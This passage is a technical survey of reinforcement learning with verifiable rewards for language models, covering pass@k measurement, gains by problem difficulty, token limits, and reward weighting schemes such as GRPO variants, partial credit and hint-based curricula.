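Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers draw *n* rollouts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate how often a random *k* of them would include a success:

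$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct rollouts out of 32, the estimate of pass@8 is 1 − (24 × 23)/(32 × 31), or 44%.

Pass@1 and pass@128 are sensitive to improvement on different problems. Raising a problem's pass rate from 50% to 90% adds 40 points to its pass@1 but almost nothing to its pass@128, because the model was already nearly certain to succeed at least once in 128 attempts. Raising the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% adds less than a point to pass@1 but lifts pass@128 from 12% to 72%.

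Triage could therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves 100 problems half the time and another 100 problems 1% of the time. After training, its success rate rises to 90% on the first group but falls to 0.1% on the second. Pass@1 then rises from 25.5% to about 45%, while pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) started the current debate by finding a reversal like this. As Yang summarises the results, the trained models did better at pass@1, but the starting models overtook them once *k* reached the hundreds. The starting models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. On two sets of competition problems, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, only 0 to 1% of the problems were solved by the trained model but not by the starting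 model.

Allowing this many attempts can make the starting model look more capable than it is. Answers in AIME, one of the two competitions, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Qu (2026) warns about such accidental successes in *Primitives and Paths* and recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of them, as Yue and colleagues did.

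With fewer attempts, the trained model usually stays ahead, but by less and less. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 8,000 updates and tested it on 1,506 maths problems.

| Attempts per problem | Starting model | After GRPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 42.6% | 23.3 |
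| 4 | 38.6% | 56.1% | 17.5 |
| 8 | 47.4% | 61.4% | 14.0 |
| 16 | 55.4% | 65.7% | 10.3 |
| 32 | 62.7% | 69.4% | 6.7 |

Most of the pass@1 gain therefore came on problems that the starting model could already solve within 32 attempts. The trained model still led at 32 attempts, though, and the comparison doesn't extend to the hundreds of attempts at which Yue and colleagues saw the reversal.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

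Yang took up the question in October 2026 with 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of them had started from models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, a case Yue and colleagues had left open. Each trained model and its starting model wrote eight answers to every problem, and Yang divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the gain from completing more answers within the token limit.
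- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often on the answers it completes.
- *Reach* is the trained model's score on problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the starting model's score on problems that the trained model failed in the same way.

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. The trained model finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Yang's method would attribute 18 of the 24 points gained to finishing more answers (30 percentage points more, at the new accuracy of 60%) and 6 to reliability (10 percentage points more accuracy, on the original 60% of answers). Counting in the other order gives 15 and 9, so the split is partly a convention. The method subtracts reach separately, before this step.

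Subtracting the starting model's exclusive successes helps account for luck. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing it eight times in a row, so each model will sometimes appear to solve a problem that the other cannot. Yang compared the 18 smaller pairs on 300 physics problems with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. In total, the trained models solved 392 problems that their starting models missed, but the starting models solved 457 that the trained models missed.

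Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points for any model on any of four sets of physics and maths problems, and that maximum was on recent competition maths. On that same set, reliability added an average of 8.1 points on problems that both the starting and trained versions could finish. This average covers only models whose starting versions finished at least 90% of their answers.

Yang rechecked the few problems that only the trained model seemed able to solve and ruled out most of them. Of 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts. Another 22 were no longer solved only by the trained model when both models wrote new answers, and in 9 the answers differed only in form, such as an option letter. That left 3 problems, and a smaller check of 23 problems found 2 more.

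The reliability gains came on borderline problems. Yang drew 40 problems that the starting model got right in one to four of eight attempts and the trained model got right more often. A second language model then looked for the step that made the difference. It found none on 12 problems, where only the form of the answer or the grading differed. On the other 28, it judged 26 steps decisive, all of which also appeared somewhere in the starting model's attempts. The starting model often wrote down the right idea but failed to carry it through.

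These results support the view that RLVR mainly makes existing skills more dependable, at least in these models. But the definition of reach is strict. If the starting model never solved a problem but ran out of tokens on one of its eight attempts, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain in most models and a third in those trained under a tight token limit. Counting them as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for one model, ProRL v2, but leave all the others below about 2 points.

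Model size may also affect reach. Four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more reach on physics than any smaller one. For the largest, most of that reach was an artifact of the grading program, which was more likely to reject a correct answer for its form when a larger model wrote it. Yang leaves open whether genuine reach grows with model size.

### The token limit as a second cutoff

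An unfinished answer earns no reward, however sound it is. The token limit therefore acts as a second cutoff, like the four-hour limit in an emergency department, and creates its own borderline cases.

A model may always solve a problem when it has enough room, but finish within the length limit only half the time. The problem's recorded pass rate is then 50%, so GRPO gives it the same large multiplier as a problem the model always finishes but gets right half the time. In the first case, though, the successful rollouts are just the shorter ones, so the update trains the model to stop sooner.

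Yang found this where the limit was tight. Four of the 20 models had trained under limits that their starting models often hit. On physics problems at those limits, finishing more answers added 7.8 points on average, and greater reliability added only 0.2. The reliability figure somewhat understates the gain, because the problems a model newly finishes are harder than the rest and lower its accuracy. On problems that both the starting and trained versions finished, reliability added 2.1 points. For the other 16 models, whose starting versions already finished at least 93% of their answers, finishing more answers added 0.2 points and reliability added 3.2.

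When Yang trained a model under a limit of about 12,000 tokens, it began using words such as "wait" and "actually" half as often. Its accuracy did not change on problems it finished both before and after training.

A generous limit can have the opposite effect, because longer reasoning then helps. Three of the released models scored below their starting models on physics at 16,000 tokens but not at the longer limits they had trained with. A comparison at only the shorter limit would suggest that training had made them worse. Yang therefore recommends comparing a trained model with its starting model at or above the limit used in training, and reporting how many answers each one finishes.

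The extra cutoff also makes it harder to interpret how gains vary with difficulty. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so a low pass rate may be due to running out of room as much as to a lack of skill, and a large gain on hard problems may come from writing shorter solutions.

### Hard problems that earn rewards but barely improve

Silent groups offer a simple explanation for why models improve little on hard problems. The model almost never solves these problems, so they almost never affect an update. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, tested whether models learn hard problems once they do earn a reward on them. They trained three small models on maths problems, three times each, and tracked the problems that the starting model solved less than 10% of the time. They called a problem "unlearnable" if the model produced at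 least one correct rollout during training but still had a pass rate below 10% at the end.

| Starting model | Learned | "Unlearnable" | Never earned a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

The rows do not add up to 100% because a problem counted as learned or unlearnable only if it had the same result in all three runs, while a single run without a reward put it in the last column.

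The silent-group explanation fits the last column, but it doesn't obviously fit the middle one, because those problems did produce successes. They might still have produced too few, so Chen and colleagues gave every problem the same proportion of correct rollouts. They sampled 32 rollouts per problem and kept one correct and seven wrong, reusing an earlier correct rollout when none of the 32 was correct. Every group then had the same GRPO multiplier, 0.33. The model now improved more slowly on the problems it had been learning, but the gap between those and the unlearnable ones remained.

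Training the smallest model on the unlearnable problems alone, in groups of 64 rollouts, did not meaningfully improve its results. Showing it correct solutions written by a larger model did not help on these problems either, although this improved its results on the others. Loosening the limits that GRPO places on each update also made no difference.

A missing reward signal therefore cannot be the whole explanation. In the school model's terms, some hard problems get little effort, but the same amount of effort also improves performance on them less, as if an hour of tutoring added fewer points for the weakest pupils.

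One reason may be that some "correct" rollouts are not worth learning from. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a model had to find the volume of the region where |x+y+z| + |x+y−z| ≤ 8 and no coordinate is negative. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 4 × 4/2 = 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. The model instead described a square with an area of 256, multiplied by one eighth without justification, and also got 32, so the checker gave it the full reward. When another language model graded the reasoning behind correct answers, it gave much lower marks on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap widened during training.

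To explain why some problems are unlearnable, Chen and colleagues calculated the direction in which correct rollouts on each problem would push the model's parameters. The directions for unlearnable problems had little in common with those for other problems, so progress on other problems would do little to help the model solve the unlearnable ones. Even near-copies of a problem with different numbers often pushed the parameters in a different direction.

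### A reanalysis, and how far to trust a difficulty label

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the smallest of the three models, using 1,023 problems and five training runs. The "unlearnable" problems did improve, so they are better described as slow to learn. Their average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 updates, a little over a third of the rate for the learnable hard problems (0.112). The rate for the easy problems was 0.380.

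The original label made them look worse than that because it depends on the final pass rate. A problem whose pass rate rises from 2% to 8% still counts as unlearnable, even though the rate has quadrupled.

A shortage of usable groups does not fully explain the slow learning. In an average run, an unlearnable problem contributed to 2.1 updates and a learnable one to 3.1. If improvement were proportional to the number of contributions, the unlearnable problems would have improved about 68% as fast as the learnable ones, not 38%. Also, 22% of the unlearnable problems contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem but still improved slowly. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' main conclusion.

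The evidence about directions was less robust. Each problem's direction was estimated by averaging over its correct rollouts, and the median number of these was 8 for unlearnable problems and 65 for easy ones. Estimates from fewer rollouts are noisier, which makes them look less alike even if the underlying directions are equally similar. In the raw data, the directions for easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to each other as those for unlearnable problems. The ratio fell to 1.5 when Chakma and colleagues used 11 correct rollouts for every problem. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct rollouts to be included in that comparison, so the ratio for the whole group remains uncertain.

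Deciding which problems to count as unlearnable was even harder. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. The published rule drops a problem if it goes without a reward in even one run, which left 74 unlearnable problems after five runs. Dropping only the problems that went without a reward in all five runs left 228. Going without a reward also didn't mean that the model couldn't solve a problem. Of 218 problems excluded for that reason, it solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts.

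Sampling noise causes much of the error in labeling problems by difficulty. If a problem is labeled hard when its measured pass rate is below 10%, then with eight rollouts it gets that label only if all eight fail. A problem with a true pass rate of 5% is not labeled hard 34% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 15% is labeled hard 27% of the time.

Chakma and colleagues measured agreement between two lists of hard problems as the share of problems on either list that appear on both. They estimate that agreement between two lists for the same unchanged model would be only 0.63 with 8 rollouts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.80 would take about 40 rollouts, 0.90 about 242, and 0.95 more than 2,000. To test the method, they predicted the agreement for 40 and 64 rollouts before measuring it, and both results fell within the predicted ranges. The numbers would differ for another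 model or set of problems because they depend on how many problems lie close to the threshold.

Training commonly uses groups of eight or sixteen attempts per problem, so many difficulty labels are based on about that many attempts. A claim that training helped "the hardest problems" may be correct on average but unreliable about which problems were hardest.

### Two ways to misread gains by difficulty

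Noisy labels can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems exactly 10% of the time and gets eight attempts at each. It will fail all eight on about 43 of them. If those 43 are labeled "unsolved" and the same model is tested on them again, it will get about 10% right, an apparent gain of ten points without any training. On the 19 or so problems with two or more successes, its measured success rate will fall from an average of 28% to about 10%. Neal and Schanzenbach had to allow for this regression to the mean in Chicago.

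The fix is to sort problems with one batch of rollouts and measure the starting pass rate with another. Yang did this for part of the token-limit analysis, using four of the eight answers to choose problems and the other four to score them.

An easy problem with a pass rate of 95% can gain at most 5 points, however much the model improves. More generally, pass rate rises fastest with skill in the middle of the range, so an equal improvement in skill on every problem will produce unequal gains in pass rate. The table uses the logistic curve from the earlier account of training updates to show the effect of a modest and a large increase in the skill number θ.

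| Starting pass rate | After a skill gain of 1 | After a skill gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% (+1.7 points) | 17% (+16 points) |
| 5% | 12.5% (+7.5 points) | 51% (+46 points) |
| 50% | 73% (+23 points) | 95% (+45 points) |
| 95% | 98.1% (+3.1 points) | 99.7% (+4.7 points) |

Larger gains on problems of medium difficulty are poor evidence by themselves that the algorithm concentrated its effort there. A short training run that gave every problem equal attention would produce the same pattern. In a longer run, the largest gains would shift toward problems that started out hard, even if the algorithm still divided its effort equally.

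### Training at the edge of competence

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided noisy difficulty labels by generating arithmetic word problems and defining difficulty as the number of operations needed, so no problem could end up in the wrong group by chance. They taught a small model of 100 million parameters to solve problems with 2 to 10 operations. It could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations if it had 128 attempts, but it could almost never solve those with 15 to 20.

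They then trained copies of this model with GRPO, each on a different range of difficulty (7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14 or 17 to 20 operations), using the same number of samples. In their tests, they counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate step was also right, which ruled out lucky successes like the volume of 32.

On problems with up to 10 operations, training raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range the model had trained on. On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by up to 42%. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any the model had practised and had almost never been solved by it before. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not produce comparable gains.

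Zhang and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides of the debate. Studies that find no new abilities tend to use standard maths and coding problems, which resemble much of what the model has already read, while studies that do find them tend to use artificial tasks that it has hardly seen.

The argument is persuasive for the harder problems, where the researchers changed only the training range and the results changed with it. It is weaker for the easy ones. The starting model's pass@128 on those was already close to 100%, so it had almost no room to rise, and the absence of a gain doesn't show that training merely sharpened old skills. The findings also come from a tiny model trained only on arithmetic stories, and may not hold for one trained on much of the internet.

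Still, the experiment gives the clearest support in this literature for the idea that borderline problems are the most useful to practise. It also shows that the benefit can extend to harder problems, since a model that practises problems with 12 operations may learn something it can use on problems with 16.

### Can long training reach problems that start at zero?

If a model's pass rate on a problem is exactly zero, more rollouts on that problem will never produce a reward, and the pass rate can rise only if the model learns something from other problems. If the pass rate is tiny but above zero, more rollouts may be enough. At one success in 10,000 attempts, ten rounds of eight rollouts per problem would produce a success on about 8 of every 1,000 problems, and more rounds would produce successes on others.

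No experiment can distinguish a pass rate of zero from a very small one, so "unsolved" means unsolved in some number of attempts. Zhang and Zhang followed 63 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, that their starting model had failed 32 times out of 32. Over 8,000 training updates, they tracked how many of these the model could solve at least once in 32 new attempts. Another 410 problems had starting pass rates between 0 and 75%. The remaining 27 started higher and exceeded 95% within 640 updates, which left little room for improvement during the rest of the run.

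By this measure, a new algorithm that gives extra weight to rare successes solved more of the 63 problems than GRPO did. Training can therefore make some apparently hopeless problems solvable. It is harder to judge how many, because the problems were chosen for having no successes in 32 attempts, so the curve had to start at zero. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% fails 32 times in a row 72% of the time, and the untrained model would solve some of the 63 if it tried again. Both algorithms benefit equally from this effect, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

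*ProRL* (2025), the best-known case for long training, reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang included a successor, ProRL v2, which had trained for 3,000 steps on a mixture that included science problems. It accounted for two of the five physics problems that only a trained model could genuinely solve. At its own token limit, it got at least half its attempts right on three problems that its starting model had failed eight times, and the reverse never happened. These results are consistent with *ProRL*'s claim, but the numbers are very small. Across the 16 models with a known number of training steps, training length was barely correlated with this stricter measure of reach (0.13), though the models also differed in their data and algorithms, which could hide a real effect.

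When Chen and colleagues kept training a model past the usual stopping point, its reward on some unlearnable problems suddenly jumped, but its results on separate test problems got worse. This looks more like memorising particular answers than learning to solve the problems, though someone who saw only the pass rates on the training problems would count it as success.

Yang found a milder version of the same limit. Repeated training on 60 hard physics problems raised the model's average pass rate on them from 10% to 28%, but didn't improve its results on 293 other hard problems or a separate test set. The model could already solve some of those 60 problems, so the gain also doesn't show that rewards can help with problems a model never solves.

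Qu more directly tested training from a success rate of zero, though the runs were short, at 150 updates. The task used two operations on a five-digit string, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. The first operation turns 12345 into 23451, and the second then turns that into 53451. Qu taught three small models each operation separately until they performed both almost perfectly, but never showed them a problem combining the two. None of the models solved any of 150 combined problems, with 64 attempts at each problem.

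After GRPO training on combined problems, two of the three models still solved none, while Gemma-3-1B reached an average pass rate of 48%. According to its training records, Gemma-3-1B could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. An earlier test on 150 other problems had not detected this ability.

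Other versions of the experiment had similar results. Qu took models that had learned only the first operation and gave them 300 worked examples of combined problems, which raised their pass rates to between 0.1% and 0.5%. GRPO then raised the rates to between 17% and 40%. When Qu gave the same models only 100 examples, their pass rates were zero before GRPO and remained zero after it.

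## Experiments that change the reward or the choice of problems in model training

In Qu's experiments, whether GRPO could learn a kind of problem at all depended on a few early successes. This suggests a test of whether the weighting of problems causes training to neglect hard ones. If it does, giving hard problems more weight, or the model more chances to solve them, should shift the gains toward them.

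A higher average score doesn't show that the gains have shifted to different problems, because the model may have learned faster on all of them. Separate scores for easy and hard problems would be better evidence. Pass@k at a large *k* also helps, since it rises mainly when the model gains or keeps some chance of solving problems it usually fails.

### Giving hard problems more weight

Heckel and colleagues tried several weightings that favour hard problems. The simplest, Linear-R, subtracts the group's average reward, as GRPO does, but divides by that average instead of the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.25 = 3 and each wrong one gets −1. The multiplier for the whole group equals the share of rollouts that failed, which is 0.75 here, compared with 0.43 under GRPO. A group with one success in eight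 gets 0.88 and a group with seven gets 0.13, whereas GRPO gives both 0.33.

The starting model solved the number puzzles about 2.5% of the time. Models trained with Linear-R or a similar rule called Plateau-R reached about 80%, compared with about 74% for GRPO and RLOO. Scores were similar under all the rules for the first 150 to 200 steps, then levelled off under GRPO and kept rising under the new rules. Many puzzles still had very low pass rates at step 220, and Heckel and colleagues suggest that the extra weight let the model keep learning from them. That is plausible, but the test scores are averages over all puzzles, so the extra six points could have come from puzzles of any difficulty.

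A rule called Uniform-R complicates the explanation. It gives every mixed group the same multiplier, so hard problems count as much as middling ones, but it also stopped at about 74%. Unlike Uniform-R, Linear-R and Plateau-R give hard problems more weight than nearly solved ones, which may explain their different results.

The advantage disappeared when the model was already competent at the start. A 3-billion-parameter model that began at 38% on the MATH competition problems finished between 53% and 56% under every rule. A smaller model that had already learned to reason from worked examples also showed no meaningful difference. By step 90 of the MATH run, almost no problems had a pass rate that was low but above zero, so the new weights affected few problems. For models like these, GRPO's weighting of mixed groups is unlikely to explain much of the neglect.

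### Discounting problems the model mostly solves

Training can also fail to reinforce a rare way of solving a problem that the model often gets right. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, and one unusual method of solving it accounts for 5% of all its rollouts. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) derives how often a group would change the model without containing an example of that method. For this problem, that happens with 45% of groups of 2, 66% of groups of 8 and 19% of groups of 32. Small groups often leave the model unchanged and large ones usually include the rare method, so the risk is highest for middle sizes.

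To fix this, they multiply GRPO's advantages by (1 − share correct)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. The table compares the resulting multipliers for groups of eight.

| Correct rollouts | GRPO | Linear-R | F-GRPO, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

F-GRPO's multiplier is largest at a pass rate of about one third. It leaves the weight of hard problems roughly unchanged and reduces the weight of those the model has nearly mastered.

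Plyusov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths, sampling eight answers per problem. To check whether smaller steps alone would have the same effect, they also ran GRPO with the learning rate lowered to match the average reduction in update size. Scores are averages over six maths benchmarks and three benchmarks on other tasks.

| Model | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@256 | Other tasks, pass@1 | Other tasks, pass@256 |
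|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.9% | 70.5% | 9.3% | 70.7% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% | 17.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% | 16.4% | 57.9% |
| F-GRPO | 38.6% | 70.3% | 19.2% | 63.3% |

GRPO reduced the share of maths problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. F-GRPO prevented nearly all of that loss but did not take the model beyond what it could already do. The lower learning rate also gave most of the benefit on maths, recovering 5.1 of the 6.2 points. It recovered only 2.0 of 7.4 points on the other tasks, so there is a stronger case that the change in weighting produced the benefit there. The discount raised maths pass@256 in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms, by 3.9 points on average, without lowering pass@1.

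A maze experiment gives better evidence about which problems benefit, because each maze had only one accepted route and the model therefore had no alternative solutions to lose. Training with GRPO produced a pass@1 of 66% to 76% and a pass@256 of 67% to 77%, depending on group size. Since 256 attempts solved hardly more mazes than one attempt did, the model had become almost certain to succeed on some mazes and almost certain to fail on the rest. With the discount, pass@256 was 76% to 97%. The discount changed which mazes benefited as well as the average, because the model kept a chance of solving mazes that it would almost always have failed after training with GRPO.

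### Scoring groups in which every answer fails

Neither GRPO nor F-GRPO learns anything from a silent group. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four rollouts while training a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems, and 69% were silent. Every answer was wrong in 55% of the groups and right in 14.5%. With a 25% pass rate on every problem, only 32% of groups would have been silent. The actual share was much higher because the model solved many problems almost always or almost never.

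One experiment replaced scoring each rollout against the others in its group with a fixed score of +1 for a correct rollout and −1 for a wrong one. When all four rollouts in a group fail, each scores −1 instead of zero, so the update makes those four answers less likely. The probability they lose goes to other answers, some of which are correct.

Nie and colleagues prove what this does on average. All *G* rollouts fail with probability (1−*p*)ᴳ, and moving away from a typical wrong answer raises the pass rate in the direction ∇*p*/(1−*p*). Multiplying the two gives

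$$(1-p)^{G}\cdot\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} \;=\; (1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla p \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla\big[\,1-(1-p)^G\,\big]$$

The expression in brackets is pass@*G*, so when every rollout fails, the average update raises the chance that at least one of *G* future rollouts will succeed.

On a very hard problem, this signal is weaker than the average suggests. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRIFT* that penalising a wrong choice spreads the probability it loses over the alternatives in proportion to how likely they already were, whether or not they are correct. If correct answers have a probability of 1%, nearly all the probability that the four failures lose goes to other wrong answers. A model with no chance of success gets no help. In their experiments, a 2-billion-parameter model that rarely succeeded stayed at 17.4% after 200 steps of fixed scoring.

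The 9-billion-parameter model's reported accuracy rose from 25.5% to 73.8% with fixed scoring but only to 28.4% with GRPO's usual scoring, averaged over seven runs each. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, as expected if silent groups were the problem: fixed scoring reached 85.8% and the usual scoring 81.7%. But on harder competition problems at that group size, fixed scoring did worse than the usual scoring, with 29.3% against 32.3%, and its three runs ranged from 21% to 43%.

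Much of the 45-point gap seems to reflect the test conditions. On 200 questions from the same benchmark, with randomly sampled answers of up to 512 tokens (training had cut answers off at 256), the untrained model already solved 81.4% at the first attempt. The model trained with GRPO's scoring solved 85.3%, and the one trained with fixed scoring solved 93.2%. A model that can solve four in five of these problems but scores 25.5% on them is probably failing on length or answer format, much as Yang found with tight token limits. Fixed scoring still led, but by about 8 points, and the two trained models' pass@100 scores were 99.0% and 99.4%, which leaves almost no room for a difference on problems that were hard in the usual sense.

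Heckel and colleagues separated the two changes more cleanly. Their new weights also push down answers in groups where every answer fails. When they removed that push from Plateau-R, its score on the number puzzles fell but stayed above GRPO's, so the extra weight on mixed groups and the use of failed groups both seem to have helped. On grade-school problems that their starting model solved only 1.3% of the time, they had to switch off the push for the first 50 to 100 steps because otherwise failed groups would have dominated the updates.

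### Partial credit and its risks

A graded reward can restore a training signal by separating bad answers from nearly good ones. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart problems. Each question came with a list of criteria worth different numbers of points, and a second language model judged whether an answer met each criterion.

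The researchers applied eight reward rules to the same 6,000 judged answers, in 1,000 groups of six. A pass-fail rule would have rewarded 21 answers and given nothing to one that scored 0.92 out of 1. In at least 979 groups, all six answers would have received zero, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. The graded rules rewarded 62% of the answers. One of them, the hybrid rule, gives up to 15 points in proportion to the score, subtracts up to 4.5 for harmful or unwanted content, and adds 5 for a perfect answer. An answer scoring 0.92 with no such content would get 13.8 points.

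The model trained on the hybrid rule reached 49.8% accuracy on a separate set of heart questions, up from 36.2%. Ahmadi and colleagues did not report training a model on the pass-fail rule, so the comparison shows how much information that rule would discard but not how much worse a model trained on it would perform. Rewarding more answers also does not guarantee more learning. A learned reward gave some credit to all 6,000 answers, but the model trained on it was not clearly better than the starting model.

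Partial credit also lets an answer make up for a serious omission. In an illustrative set of criteria for a question about chest pain, advising immediate emergency evaluation earns 2 points, telling the person to call emergency services earns 2, and mentioning warning signs earns 1. An answer that omits the advice to call still earns 9 of the 20 points under the hybrid rule. If all six answers in a group omit it, GRPO still reinforces the best of them.

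GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which exaggerates small differences in score. One answer that scores 0.62 among five that score 0.60 gets an advantage of 2.24, the same as one correct answer among five wrong ones. If the difference comes from an error by the judge, the model learns that error as strongly as it would learn a correct answer. The same judge also marked the final test, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's biases. A clinician who reviewed 56 answers from the best model found most of them acceptable but rated 8 as risking serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them. Whether partial credit contributed to those harmful answers is unknown without a similar review of a model trained on pass-fail rewards.

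Another kind of graded reward gives credit for steps within an answer. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, cut each maths solution at five points and had the model finish it four times from each cut. If the success rate rose from one cut to the next, the steps in between got credit. After the same number of updates, accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. But the extra continuations used 91% of all the tokens the model wrote, so the tokens needed for 584 ordinary updates were enough for only 50 of these, and accuracy with equal tokens was 14.3 points lower. In a separate test that gave the step credit a very large weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% during training. Singh and colleagues think the training may have optimised the substitute reward too hard.

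### Help with problems the model never solves

Changing weights and scores can do little for a problem the model has no chance of solving, so the model may first need an easier version. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) collected maths problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed 64 times out of 64, and rewrote each one at several levels of difficulty. The model first sees four possible answers, then ten, then part of the answer (such as the first digit of 101), and finally the original question. A problem moves up a level once the model gets at least half its attempts right. With four options, accuracy was 33.8% before any training, compared with 25% for guessing.

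The table compares this method with GRPO on the original problems, for the Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. BigMath-Hard consists of problems that met the same 64-failure rule.

| Model and training | BigMath-Hard | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 0% | 46.9% | 35.9% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 6.4% | 31.9% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, easier versions first | 10.1% | 51.7% | 40.9% |
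| Llama, untrained | 0% | 3.8% | 13.2% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0% | 0.7% | 9.9% |
| Llama, easier versions first | 8.6% | 4.2% | 17.7% |

The gains on BigMath-Hard went to the problems with the lowest initial success rates, so the choice of which problems benefit did change, although about nine in ten attempts still failed. Some of Qwen's rise from zero will be regression to the mean, so its 3.7-point lead over GRPO is a fairer measure of the improvement. The evidence that training widened the range of problems the model can solve is weaker. At 128 attempts per problem, Qwen scored 3.3 points higher on AIME 2024 than the untrained model, a difference of one problem out of 30.

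Training should also neglect some hopeless problems. Of the 8,922 problems that Qwen failed 64 times, many had missing information or a wrong official answer. Chen, Prasad and colleagues kept only the 958 on which a much stronger model agreed with the official answer. This filter surely also removed some sound but very difficult problems, but Llama still scored 32.2% on a separate maths test after training on the 958, compared with 24.2% after training on all 8,922. A rule that gives extra weight to problems the model fails would put much of that weight on the faulty ones.

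A trainer can reveal part of a solution instead of changing the question. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) have the model first try each problem without help. If every attempt fails, they reveal one more piece of a reference solution on the next pass through the training set, and if any attempt succeeds, they reveal one piece fewer. When a hint leads to a better answer, they train the model to write that answer to the original question without the hint, so that it doesn't come to depend on help.

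For the same number of attempts, giving hints on some of them makes at least one success more likely if a hint raises an attempt's chance of success. Suppose a hint raises that chance from 1% to 20%. Sixteen attempts without hints produce at least one success 15% of the time, while eight without hints and eight with them do so 85% of the time. With eight attempts per problem, the hints tend to shrink once the pass rate without hints exceeds about 8%. In a simulation by Phan and colleagues, GRPO without hints learned the easy problems but made no progress on the hard ones, on both the training problems and new ones. This neglect of hard problems is expected from the weighting, and the simulation is simple enough to rule out most other causes.

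Luo and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning works best on problems of medium difficulty, and they teach the hard ones in a different way. They give less weight to correct answers on very easy and very hard problems. When the model gets an answer wrong, it learns from one of its own correct solutions, if necessary one saved from earlier in training. The method averaged 79.5% on five science and tool-use benchmarks, compared with 70.0% for GRPO. But it changes several parts of training at once, and an average over benchmarks doesn't show whether the model improved on hard problems.

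### Choosing problems near a pass rate of one half

If a model learns most from borderline problems, a trainer could choose more of them. Their groups of rollouts almost always produce a training signal and get GRPO's largest multiplier, so the model should learn more from each rollout. Singh and colleagues tested this on six small models. At each step they drew 24 maths problems, predicted the model's chance of solving each one before the model wrote anything, and trained on the six whose predicted chances were closest to one half, plus two random ones.

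As intended, the filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting that used the standard learning rate. For the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, but the other four showed no significant gain on the same problems. Choosing at random from the 24 did not help, so the benefit came from which problems the filter picked. DAPO's method of discarding silent groups lowered accuracy by 1.8 points where it was tested, because the discarded rollouts still counted toward the budget.

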